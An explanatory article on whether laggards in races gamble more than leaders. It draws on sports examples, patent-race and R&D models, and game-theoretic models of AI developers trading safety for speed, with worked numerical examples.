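# Do competitors who are behind take more risks than leaders? From sport and patent races to AI safety

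## What counts as a gamble in a race

In economics, a race is a contest in which competitors build up progress over time and the reward goes to whoever is ahead at the end or reaches the goal first. Economists have used the idea to study firms seeking the same patent, fund managers, athletes and, more recently, the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An old question is whether competitors who are behind take more risks than the leader. Sports fans tend to think they do, because a team that is losing late in the game has little left to protect. With AI, the answer also matters to people outside the race, because the risks a developer takes may expose everyone to disaster.

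### Ranks, gaps and prizes

Economists use "contest" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In a survey of contest experiments, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee reserve it for competitions in which people spend money, time or effort to win and cannot recover them. A race is a contest that unfolds over time, and Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic contests and the discouragement effect*, groups it with others such as the tug-of-war and the elimination contest. Much of the evidence on risk-taking comes from tournaments. Genakos (2017), in *The ‘choke factor’*, explains that a tournament's prizes are known in advance, most of the reward goes to the top finishers, and competitors are judged by how they do relative to one another.

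For example, the owner of a car dealership might promise a bonus to whoever sells the most cars in December. By the 20th, one salesperson has sold fourteen, another eleven and a third four. Their places on that date are their interim ranks. The salesperson with fourteen is the leader, and the other two are laggards. The gap is the distance between a laggard and the leader, which is three cars for one laggard and ten for the other. The contest is winner-take-all because second place earns nothing extra.

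Few real contests are so stark. Weightlifting championships give medals to the top three, although the gold medallist gets most of the fame, as Genakos and Pagliero (2012) note in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. Models of AI development differ on the same point. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the race ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no finishing line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm that is behind in that model still has an income to lose, which weakens the idea that laggards can risk anything.

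### Variance and long shots

Two choices can be equally good on average but differ in how widely their results scatter. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the possible results from their mean. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, illustrate it with a shooting contest between friends. You take either ten free throws, which are worth two points each in this game and which you make 60% of the time, or ten three-pointers, which you make 40% of the time. Both options average 12 points, but the variance is 9.6 for the free throws and 21.6 for the three-pointers, so choosing three-pointers makes very high and very low scores more likely.

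Which plan is better depends on the score you have to beat. If your friend has already shot and has 16 points, the free throws beat that about 5% of the time and the three-pointers about 17%. If your friend has only 9 points, the free throws are the better plan, winning 83% of the time compared with 62% for the three-pointers. The better plan changes because your position does, even though the shots and your taste for risk stay the same.

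The same logic can justify a choice that is worse on average. "Long shot" here means a small chance of a large gain, often with a lower average result. If your three-point accuracy falls to 35%, ten attempts yield 10.5 points on average instead of 12, but they still beat a score of 16 about 9% of the time, roughly twice as often as the free throws. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) presents a general method for deciding how much average score an underdog should give up for more variance.

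In ice hockey, a well-known long shot for a team losing near the end is to replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its own net empty. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated the effect from the 2015–16 season of the National Hockey League (NHL). With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalkeeper triples the trailing team's chance to 1.97%, but raises the opponent's to 4.30%, more than six times what it was. The trailing team loses goals on average but gains league points, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, while an equaliser is worth a great deal. Asness and Brown calculate that a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, whereas coaches commonly wait until the last minute or so.

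Whether a move counts as a gamble depends on which outcome is measured. Pulling the goalkeeper makes the score more volatile but the team less likely to lose, so Asness and Brown describe it as a form of insurance. A coach who does it looks reckless if risk is measured in goals, but prudent if it is measured in results. A finding that laggards take more risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome became riskier.

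*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) formalizes these ideas in a model that can be solved exactly. Two competitors each choose, moment by moment, between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action adds progress at a steady rate of 1. The risky action adds progress at an average rate of 1 + π, with random fluctuations whose variance is σ². If π is positive, the risky action makes more progress on average than the safe one. If π is negative, it is a long shot in the strict sense, because it makes less progress on average and its only advantage is its variance. Staying in the contest costs money whichever action a competitor chooses, and either competitor may leave permanently at any time.

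### Four responses to being behind

The salesperson who is three cars short could work Sundays. They could stop chasing single buyers and spend the remaining days on a taxi firm that might order eight cars but will probably order none. They could skip the credit checks, which speeds up every sale but leaves the dealership with some customers who will never pay. Or they could give up on the bonus and go home at five.

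These are, in order, more effort, more variance, a cut in safety, and giving up. (Competitors can also sabotage each other, which *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* treats as a separate effect.) The four have different causes, and evidence about one can be useless for understanding another, though people often lump them together as what "desperate" competitors do.

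Effort and variance can move in opposite directions. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) studies a tournament in which two equally able players first choose how risky a method to use and then how hard to work. Each player's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. If both players pick the risky method, the outcome depends more on luck and less on effort. If luck is normally distributed and the players are level, doubling the typical size of the random difference between them halves what an extra unit of effort adds to the chance of winning, so working hard stops being worthwhile. The economist Hans Hvide showed in 2002 that rational players can therefore choose maximum risk and minimal effort. A researcher who measured only their effort or only their choice of method could misjudge how much they wanted the prize.

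A poor result may come from a long shot that failed or from a half-hearted attempt at something easy, and results alone cannot show which. Genakos and Pagliero chose weightlifting because the sport records risk and performance separately. Athletes must announce the weight they will attempt, which reveals the risk they chose, and the lift then succeeds or fails, which reveals how well they performed. Most earlier studies had to infer risk-taking from how much results varied. Giving up can also look like caution in the data, because a competitor who has stopped trying stops taking long shots.

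### Why a safety cut is more than extra variance

Cutting safety usually makes a competitor faster but risks disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies the simplest version of this trade-off in a laboratory game. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Over five rounds, the minimum length of a game, a player who was always Unsafe covered 7.5 steps and one who was always Safe covered 5. The extra steps were certain, but each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. That chance was proportional to the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With the 60%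 maximum, a player who was Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

Playing Unsafe differs from swapping free throws for three-pointers. The shooter's scores vary more around the same average, while the Unsafe player is certain to progress faster but takes on a danger unrelated to anyone's speed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, luck plays no part in who wins and matters only afterwards. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If a leader with capability 1.0 keeps its safety level at 0.8, it scores 0.2. A laggard with capability 0.9 can overtake it with certainty by choosing a safety level of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.3. The laggard's AI then has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

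Cutting back on safety widens the spread of final outcomes, so it is fair to call it a gamble, but sports evidence on variance applies to it poorly. One of the closer studies is *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022), which looks at biathletes, who miss more targets when they ski faster. In its model, the gain in speed and the added mistakes cancel out on average, so the choice of speed affects only the variance. A developer who skips a month of testing has no reason to expect the time saved to exactly offset the added mistakes.

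Gambles also differ in who bears the loss. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the setback hits only the player who took the risk. The same is true in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of AI development in which developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but carry a personal risk of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), it affects every state. People may be more willing to risk their own prize than everybody's, or less willing, and we cannot learn which from an experiment with private losses.

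A shared disaster also weakens the "nothing to lose" argument. The hockey team can ignore the risk of a second goal because it would lose the game anyway. A laggard in an AI race can ignore the risk of disaster only if it regards losing as nearly as bad. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely. They give a team's own success a value of 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 minus the enmity. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose to a careful rival but could win for certain by cutting its safety level to 0.4, meaning a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster. With enmity at 0.5, losing is worth 0.5 and the cut is worth only 0.4, so the laggard should accept defeat. With the same gap between the teams but enmity at 1, losing is worth 0, so the laggard should make the cut.

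### The competing views

Theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no competitor gains by changing only its own, even if the outcome is terrible for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe one way to reach an equilibrium, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others until reducing them further would no longer benefit it.

From different assumptions about prizes, exits and disasters, five views have emerged:

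- Laggards gamble and leaders play safe, a result that Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, derived for a race in which firms choose between low-variance and high-variance technologies.
- Competitors who are far behind lose heart and reduce their effort or drop out, which Konrad calls the discouragement effect, while the serious risks come from rivals who are close together.
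- People gamble to escape a low rank, and above all the last place, even when little money hangs on it.
- Where the danger is shared, the leader's caution matters most, because the leader is the likeliest to build the dangerous technology first and a close pursuer tempts it to skimp.
- The most dangerous competitor is a capable laggard that dreads its rival's victory, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, since it can still win but only by cutting corners.

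All five bear on whether AI developers who trail would cut their safety margins more than the frontrunners would. The question has become practical. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. Heads of rival American firms soon voiced support, but each firm may expect a competitor to press ahead if it slows down. Governments could reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. Trailing developers would be the greatest threat to an agreement on pacing if they are more likely to cut safety, but if leaders are more likely to do so because a pursuer is close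 behind them, monitoring only the trailing developers would miss the main danger.

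## The case that those behind gamble and leaders play safe

The belief that competitors who are behind gamble while leaders play safe follows from simple arithmetic about who benefits when results become less predictable, and does not depend on anyone's nerve or desperation.

### The chance of an upset

Suppose two competitors will each finish with a score, and the leader's will be d points higher on average. Each score varies around its own average in a bell curve (a normal distribution), with a typical spread, or standard deviation, of s1 for the leader and s2 for the laggard. The scores may also rise and fall together, as the speeds of two sailing boats do in the same wind. The correlation ρ measures this from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they move exactly together.

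The leader wins if its score minus the laggard's is above zero. This difference also follows a bell curve, with an average of d and a variance of s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2. The leader therefore wins with probability

Φ(d / √(s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Skinner applies the same formula to team sports, without the correlation term. The leader wants the square root to be small, which generally means less variance and more correlation. The laggard wants the opposite.

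With a gap of one point, the formula gives these results:

| Leader's spread | Laggard's spread | Correlation | Laggard's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 24% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 38% |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 37% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 6% |

The laggard raises its chance of winning from 24% to 38% by tripling its own spread. It should be willing to give up as much as 1.24 points of average score to do this, which is more than the gap it started with, because with a spread of 3 it could be 2.24 points behind on average and still win 24% of the time. Variance alone can never raise its chance past 50%, though, because its average score is still below the leader's. Even a spread of 10 gives it only a 46% chance.

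A leader gains little by making its own performance more predictable. Against a laggard with a spread of 3, removing all the luck from the leader's performance cuts the laggard's chance of winning only from 38% to 37%. Copying the laggard works far better. When both spreads are 1, a leader that imitates the laggard closely enough to bring the correlation between their performances to 0.8 cuts the laggard's chance to 6%. Even when the laggard takes the big gamble, the leader does better to take the same gamble, which cuts the laggard's chance to 30%, than to avoid it. An observer might call that leader reckless, although it is protecting its lead.

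However, extra variance helps the laggard only when s2 is larger than ρ times s1. If the laggard is much steadier than the leader but its results are correlated with the leader's, adding a little variance can hurt its chances, because this at first makes its results resemble the leader's more closely.

Being behind is also a poor reason to gamble if the gamble lowers the average score and plenty of time remains. When a game has four times as many plays, the expected score difference between two teams quadruples but the typical random variation only doubles, so averages matter more in a long game. Skinner considers a basketball team that makes 50% of its two-pointers and 30% of its three-pointers, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching to three-pointers lowers the team's average score by 10% and raises the variance by about 90%. Although the team is the underdog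 from the start, it should switch only when its deficit exceeds roughly 0.39 points for each possession left, which is about 4 points with 10 possessions to go, or 16 points with 40.

Leaders should sometimes accept a worse average result to make a comeback less likely. In basketball, a team can deliberately foul the opponent's worst free-throw shooter, a tactic called "Hack-a-Shaq" after the player Shaquille O'Neal. The opponent then takes two one-point shots instead of trying for a two-point basket. At equal success rates the average is the same, but the free throws have half the variance. Skinner calculates that the tactic helps a team with a solid lead and not too much time left, even against an opponent that makes 55% of its free throws and only 50% of its two-pointers.

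### Races without a final whistle

Firms that compete on technology make choices repeatedly, and the leader earns money in the meantime. Cabral's 2003 paper models this as a race with infinitely many periods, in which players choose between low-variance and high-variance ways to advance. It gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. Cabral presents the result as a formal version of the sporting intuition that a laggard has nothing to lose. The result doesn't establish whether the same pattern occurs in races that don't meet these conditions.

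*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) uses a related model to explain why the pattern appears even when no deadline is approaching. Two firms with fixed research budgets repeatedly choose between two research paths, a and b, and each success moves a firm up one step. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while firms on different paths have independent results. Cabral's example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. A particular ceramic either works or doesn't, whichever laboratory tries it.

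In every period the firms divide a total income of 1. The leader's share grows with its lead until, at some distance, it takes everything. Let p(s) be a firm's current income when it is s steps ahead, and v(s) the average income per period it can expect from then on. When the two paths are equally promising, Cabral's equations give

v(s) − ½[v(s − 1) + v(s + 1)] = k × [p(s) − v(s)],

where k is a positive number. The left side compares staying put with an even chance of moving one step forward or back. A leader far enough ahead earns 1 now but expects less than 1 over time, because its lead may not last. The right side is then positive, so the leader prefers to stay put. For a laggard earning nothing, the signs reverse and movement is welcome.

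The laggard loses less from falling one step further behind than it gains from coming one step closer. It still has something to lose, because a wider gap would take longer to close.

### Choosing a worse path because it is different

A leader that wants to keep its lead can choose the same path as the laggard, since neither firm can then gain on the other. The laggard wants to choose a different path. When both paths are equally promising, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so in equilibrium each firm picks a path at random with equal odds.

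Now suppose that path a succeeds 50% of the time and path b only 40%. If both firms are on a, the gap never changes. If the leader is on a and the laggard on b, the gap shrinks when b succeeds and a fails, which happens 20% of the time, and grows in the reverse case, which happens 30% of the time. The laggard loses a tenth of a step per period on average by choosing b, but it has no other way to catch a leader that is on a.

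Cabral shows that when one path is only slightly better, both firms still choose at random, but the leader picks the better path more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The expected gap therefore grows, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. In earlier models, the gap grew because the two firms together earned more when they were far apart, so the leader had more at stake in pulling away and worked harder. Cabral rules this out by fixing both total income and budgets. A laggard that keeps falling further behind on an unpopular line of research may therefore still be working hard and choosing sensibly.

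The result holds only under fairly narrow conditions. If path a is much better than path b, both firms choose a. If the firms' results are more alike on the worse path than on the better one, the gap between them may shrink instead of growing. The firms in the model also choose simultaneously. Cabral conjectures that a leader that could see its rival's choice first would pull away faster, while a laggard with the same advantage would have some protection.

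The number of competitors also matters. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader "covers" its rival by matching its moves. The best strategy is far more complicated in a larger fleet, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research races with more than two firms.

Competitors who are behind can also turn to unusual methods because the standard one has become too expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms that can each use a standard method or a "crazy" one, which succeeds less often for the same effort. The standard method costs a follower more the further it falls behind, because the follower has to acquire all the knowledge and skills that the leader already has, while the cost of the crazy method stays the same. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method. A single success with either method puts it in front.

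Andrews's example also comes from superconductors. In the mid-1980s most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked at an IBM laboratory in Zurich that others in the field considered a backwater, tried perovskites, a family of metal oxides, and broke the temperature record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and mastering them would have taken a long time. Cabral's laggard chooses an unusual path because the leader isn't on it, whereas Andrews's chooses it because it takes less effort than catching up on the standard one. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell which motive was behind it, yet the two motives call for different responses. Help with catching up would bring Andrews's laggard back to the standard method, but Cabral's would still want to avoid the leader's path.

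### Patience and close races

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a continuous-time race in which the players' choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not which way it drifts on average. In a 2004 version of the paper, they assume that each player continuously receives income that rises with its position but stays within fixed bounds. They prove that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

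Patience matters because an impatient player cares mainly about the next payment. Suppose a firm receives 55% of the market's income when it is one step ahead, 65% when it is two steps ahead and 95% when it is three steps ahead. For a firm two steps ahead, a gamble with equal chances of moving to a one-step or three-step lead averages 75%, so an impatient leader takes it. A very patient leader thinks about the distant future, when either firm might be ahead, and expects to average only slightly more than half of the income over time. Its current 65% is better than that, so it would prefer to keep its lead at two steps. Cabral proves a version of this for the choice between research paths. The expected gap grows at every size of lead if players are patient enough and the paths are nearly equal.

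More surprisingly, Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both firms choose the risky option when neither is far ahead, so that a dominant firm soon emerges. The two firms' combined payoff must be higher when one is ahead than when they are level. If one firm's gain were always exactly the other's loss, they would not both choose risk, because a fluctuation that helped one would hurt the other. Many markets meet the condition. In Andrews's model, firms with equally good products undercut each other until neither makes a profit, while a firm one step ahead makes one. Both firms in a tie therefore want it to end, even though each risks ending up behind.

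Later writers tend to cite the simple half of this result. *Penalizing Underdogs*, a study of how firms innovate when they cannot easily adjust their resources, lists Anderson and Cabral among the research behind the idea that laggards invest more in innovation and pursue high-variance technologies, while leaders prefer safer, incremental ones. But the players in Anderson and Cabral's model do not choose how much to invest. The leader in a close race may also gamble as much as its pursuer, so evidence of a narrow leader taking large risks would not refute the theory.

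Liu allows for two things that Anderson and Cabral leave out: a risky move may be worse on average, and a competitor may quit. In this model, the follower always gambles while it stays in the race, however poor the odds. The paper's title calls this gamble a Hail Mary, after the long, desperate pass in American football. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The follower would then be paying to stay in a race it could not win, so the chance to gamble is its only reason to stay. The worse the long shot, the smaller the gap at which the follower quits. Without a long shot, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

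In Liu's model, the leader plays safe whenever the risky move is no better than the safe one on average. If the risky move is somewhat better, the leader avoids it while the race is close but takes it when the follower is about to quit. A lucky result would then drive the follower out for good, and the lead is large enough that an unlucky one would do little harm. If the risky move is sufficiently better, both competitors always take it. So a leader may gamble because it is comfortably ahead, the opposite of what the simple theory suggests.

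### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results concern two rivals competing for one advantage. If the loser also gets a prize, each of the two still prefers whatever raises its chance of finishing first, although it is willing to give up less for that chance when the prizes are closer in value. Liu extends the model to include a prize for the loser and finds the same patterns of gambling.

In a larger field, how much risk to take depends on what share of the entrants win. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) analyses contests in which that share is fixed. When fewer than half win, a competitor should increase its variance and reduce its correlation with the others. When more than half win, it should reduce its variance and increase its correlation. In a big field of equally able competitors with normally distributed scores,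 a competitor that doubles the spread of its scores raises its chance of finishing in the top tenth from 10% to 26%. If the top nine-tenths win, the same change cuts its chance of winning from 90% to 74%.

Nobody in that field is behind, so the number of prizes can cause gambling on its own. A competitor's incentive to gamble depends on their position relative to the prize cutoff. Someone in ninth place out of ten is behind if only first place wins a prize, but has something to protect if only last place is penalized. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) confirms that competitors in a weak position should maximize variability and those in a strong position should minimize it. It also finds that a moderate amount is sometimes best for those in between, so a small change in rank need not move a competitor from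 caution to recklessness.

The risk of ruin weakens the advice to take as much variance as possible. In the formula, a laggard can widen its spread without limit, but a real competitor can run out of money. Suppose that a laggard has a stake of 1, the leader has 2 and isn't betting, and only fair bets are available. The laggard's best plan is to bet everything on slightly more than doubling its stake, which works just under half the time. With a stake of 0.2, it would overtake the leader less than 10% of the time. As long as ruin is no worse than losing, the laggard should still try. If a bankrupt firm also loses the income from second place, it may do better to hold back.

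Hiding competitors' positions from each other weakens the claim that leaders play safe more than the claim that those behind gamble. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (2014) describes and extends a contest that the economists Seel and Strack introduced in 2013. Each player watches their own score move at random, can stop at any time, and is out if the score reaches zero. The highest final score wins, and no player can see the others' scores or when they stop.

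When two players both start at 1, both gamble heavily although neither is behind. If one stopped at once, a rival who anticipated this could keep going until their own score reached either 1.01 or zero. The rival would reach 1.01 and win about 99% of the time. Stopping at once is therefore a poor strategy, and in equilibrium each player's final score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

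*Gambling in contests with regret* (2013) notes that when players start from different points, some may have a positive chance of going broke. If the leader starts at 2 and the laggard at 1, the laggard goes broke half the time in equilibrium, and otherwise its final score is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The leader's final score is spread evenly over the same range, and the laggard wins one contest in four. The laggard still takes the more desperate gamble, but the leader cannot play safe because it doesn't know what score would be enough to win.

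Finally, all these models include only the competitors' own gains and losses from the race. They leave out disasters that would hurt every competitor, which give even a laggard something to lose. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the race to build superintelligent AI, argues that a laggard who cannot win might as well lose in the way that makes a disaster less likely.

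## The case that those far behind give up and close rivals take the risks

A competitor that is behind can also give up. In the 1980s, economists who modelled patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, often found that a firm only slightly behind would quit. Their models dealt mainly with how much firms spend on research and development (R&D), and only secondarily with how risky that research is. But they are still relevant to risk-taking, because if laggards quit early, few are left to gamble, and the firms under most pressure are those close enough to overtake one another.

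### Why drawing level may be worth little

Despite its name, the discouragement effect can come from calculation alone. Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two rounds. In each round both spend money, the one who spends more wins, and neither gets any money back. If they have won one round each, the winner of the third round takes the prize. In equilibrium each then spends a random amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50, and wins half the time, so each expects to gain nothing. A player who has lost the first round would therefore have to spend money in the second just to reach a position with no expected gain, and does better to give up.

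Luck weakens the effect. Suppose instead that a player's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total spending. If each player has won one round, each spends 25 on the third and expects to gain 25. In the second round, a win is therefore worth 25 to the laggard but 75 to the leader, who takes the full 100 by winning and drops to 25 by losing. The laggard stays in and spends about 5, while the leader spends about 14. Both spend far less than the 25 they would each spend in a third round, when they are level.

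Laggards also invest less when rivals sell nearly the same product. Ioannou, Makris and Ornaghi (2021), in *R&D Productivity And The Nexus Between Product Substitutability And Innovation*, model two firms that invest in better technology and then compete for customers. The more easily customers can switch between the products, the more of their profits two evenly matched firms compete away, so a laggard gains less by catching up and has less reason to invest. People who played the firms' roles in a laboratory behaved largely as the model predicts.

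### How a tiny head start can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed how extreme discouragement can become. In its first model, two firms seek the same patent. Research costs each firm a fixed amount per unit of time, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, meaning how long it has been doing research. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience. One firm researching alone would expect a profit, but both would lose money on average if neither ever quit. Firm 1 starts slightly earlier than firm 2, and a firm that stops cannot return.

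The argument runs backwards from the later part of the race:

1. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so firm 1 stays ahead for as long as it continues.
2. If both keep going, firm 1 is the first to reach the point at which it would break even against a rival that never quits. From then on, firm 2 cannot drive it out.
3. Firm 2 has less experience at that moment and would lose money by fighting on, so it quits.
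4. Just before that moment, firm 1 knows that its rival is about to quit, so it stays. Firm 2 knows this too and quits earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier moment, so firm 2 never starts.

Fudenberg and his co-authors call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. In principle, a head start of one day would be enough to make firm 2 give up. Luck still decides when the discovery comes, and firm 2 might have had almost as good a chance as firm 1 of making it. But firm 2 can never overtake firm 1 in experience, so it can never force firm 1 to quit. The result also depends on the patent being worth too little to pay for both research programmes. Otherwise, neither firm would have a reason to leave.

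A laggard has a reason to compete if it can leapfrog, or pull ahead of the leader before the race ends. This can happen if the research has two stages and the first ends with a preliminary invention. The more experienced firm is more likely to make that invention first, but its rival may beat it. The former leader is then a whole stage behind and may be the one to quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard in this version may drop out at the start, stay until a certain date, or stay in unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough.

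Secrecy can make leapfrogging possible even without luck. In the third model, each firm moves forward zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's move only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so hurrying is wasteful. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles exact ties. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. When the leader needs one more step, the equilibrium is as follows:

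| Gap | Leader takes two steps | Laggard takes two steps | Laggard quits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the firms are level) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 step | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 steps or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a gap of one step, neither firm can safely be predictable. If the leader were certain to take the cheap single step, the laggard would sprint and force a tie. If it were certain to sprint, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted its money. The laggard wins 12% of the time, and its average winnings exactly cover its average spending.

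Laggards give up sooner when firms learn of each other's moves faster. If the firms learn twice as often, a laggard competes only when it is at most half a step behind. As the delay approaches zero, even the smallest head start again decides the race.

A sprint in this model costs money, whereas a developer that skips safety tests to go faster creates danger. If danger deterred firms in the same way as expense, level rivals would cut safety most, and neither a comfortable leader nor a hopeless laggard would bother. Anderson and Cabral's result for variance is consistent with this, since both firms in their model may gamble when neither is far ahead. But the analogy is loose, because a firm pays for a sprint whether it wins or loses, while a firm that would otherwise lose everything may not mind a danger that only matters if it wins. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since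 studied R&D competition in which advancing the technology risks a disaster for both firms.

### Who spends more, and who gambles more

In other models, the laggard stays in the race but spends less than the leader. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) models a race with two stages and uncertain progress. The leader works harder than the laggard, and both increase their efforts if the laggard catches up. Harris and Vickers reached the same two conclusions in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) for a race in which the gap can keep changing. One reason the leader works harder is that a firm near the finish wins the whole prize by completing its next stage, while a firm further back must still pay for the remaining stages before it can win. If the prize is 100 and the last stage will cost 40, completing the last stage is worth 100, but completing the one before is worth at most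 60.

When people played this kind of race for real money, their behavior did not closely match the theory. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders invested no more than laggards who were not far behind, and that a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

The theory also leaves something out. In most of these models, a firm that has worked on a stage for five years is no likelier to complete it tomorrow than a firm that began this morning. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops that assumption. A firm's chance of making the discovery, per unit of time, is

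λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z its accumulated knowledge, which grows with effort and may fade with time. The weights λ and γ set how much each contributes. The exponent ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings constant returns (ψ = 1), diminishing returns (ψ below 1) or increasing returns (ψ above 1).

Suppose laboratories are competing to make a discovery by growing cultures of bacteria. Cultures already growing may succeed without further spending, so a laboratory with many of them needs to start fewer new ones. The leader has the most cultures, so it cuts back the most, and the laggard outspends it.

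Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 sets of assumptions and set aside a few that gave unreliable results. With constant returns, the laggard always outspent the leader. With increasing returns, the laggard did so at every point in the race in only 13% of cases, because it may hold back until it has built up enough knowledge of its own. Outspending the leader doesn't make the laggard the favourite. In one example with constant returns, where the laggard starts with no knowledge and the leader with plenty, the laggard has a 14% chance of winning if the race ends almost immediately and only a 28% chance if it goes on for long. The leader can therefore relax without losing much.

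Even in this model, a firm with little knowledge gets discouraged and spends less when its rival's knowledge grows, while a firm with plenty spends more. With constant returns to knowledge, the two firms' combined spending is highest when their knowledge is unequal. With increasing returns, in 74% of cases it is highest when their knowledge is equal. So whether close rivals push each other hardest depends on the returns to knowledge, which outsiders can seldom measure. Under Doraszelski's formula, a leader with enough knowledge can also win without doing any more work. As Doraszelski acknowledges, the leader would have more reason to keep spending if old knowledge were useful only in combination with new effort.

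Park's *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models both spending and risk in a two-stage race between firms with different potential for innovation. The leader invests more than the laggard, and both compete harder in the later stage. But the laggard is more likely to choose a riskier research path over a safer one that requires the same effort on average.

In Liu's model, the laggard gambles until it quits, and the gap at which it quits depends on the ratio of the leader's expected winnings per unit of time to the cost of staying in. When the risky move is good enough for both competitors to use it, raising this ratio from 2 to 4 widens this gap by about 73%. If the organizer has a small budget, giving all the prize money to the winner keeps the laggard in for longest. With a larger budget, a nearly equal split can keep both competitors in indefinitely, because the laggard then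 earns enough to cover its costs.

A competitor who is behind may take risks at one gap but give up at a wider one. A study that compares all laggards with all leaders could average these two responses together and find no difference in risk-taking.

### When survival matters more than winning

A struggling firm may run out of money before anyone wins the race. The organizational scholars James March and Zur Shapira argued in 1992 that how people respond to this depends on whether they focus on the target they hope to reach or on the survival point, at which their resources run out. People below their target who focus on it take more risk the further below it they are, while people who focus on survival take less risk the closer they come to ruin.

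A laggard is often both short of its target and close to ruin. A drug company might be a year behind its rival and have four months of cash left. Its managers may bet the remaining money on an unproven compound if they are thinking about the rival, or cancel their boldest project and license out an old product if they are thinking about the payroll. The company is equally far behind in both cases, and a purely calculating firm that thought bankruptcy no worse than defeat would gamble in both. The theory therefore depends on the claim that attention itself changes the choice.

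*Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) tested the idea in four randomized studies. In the first, participants focused on a target chose a risky option more often when they were below it than above it. This supports the part of the theory about targets, but it is weaker evidence about firms, where lenders and employees may force managers to think about survival whatever their ambitions.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a related idea, threat rigidity, in 1981. They argued that an organization under threat takes in less information, concentrates decisions at the top and falls back on familiar routines. Such an organization is unlikely to try an unusual line of research. But rigidity doesn't guarantee safety, because a firm that routinely releases products quickly and repairs them later will probably keep doing so under threat.

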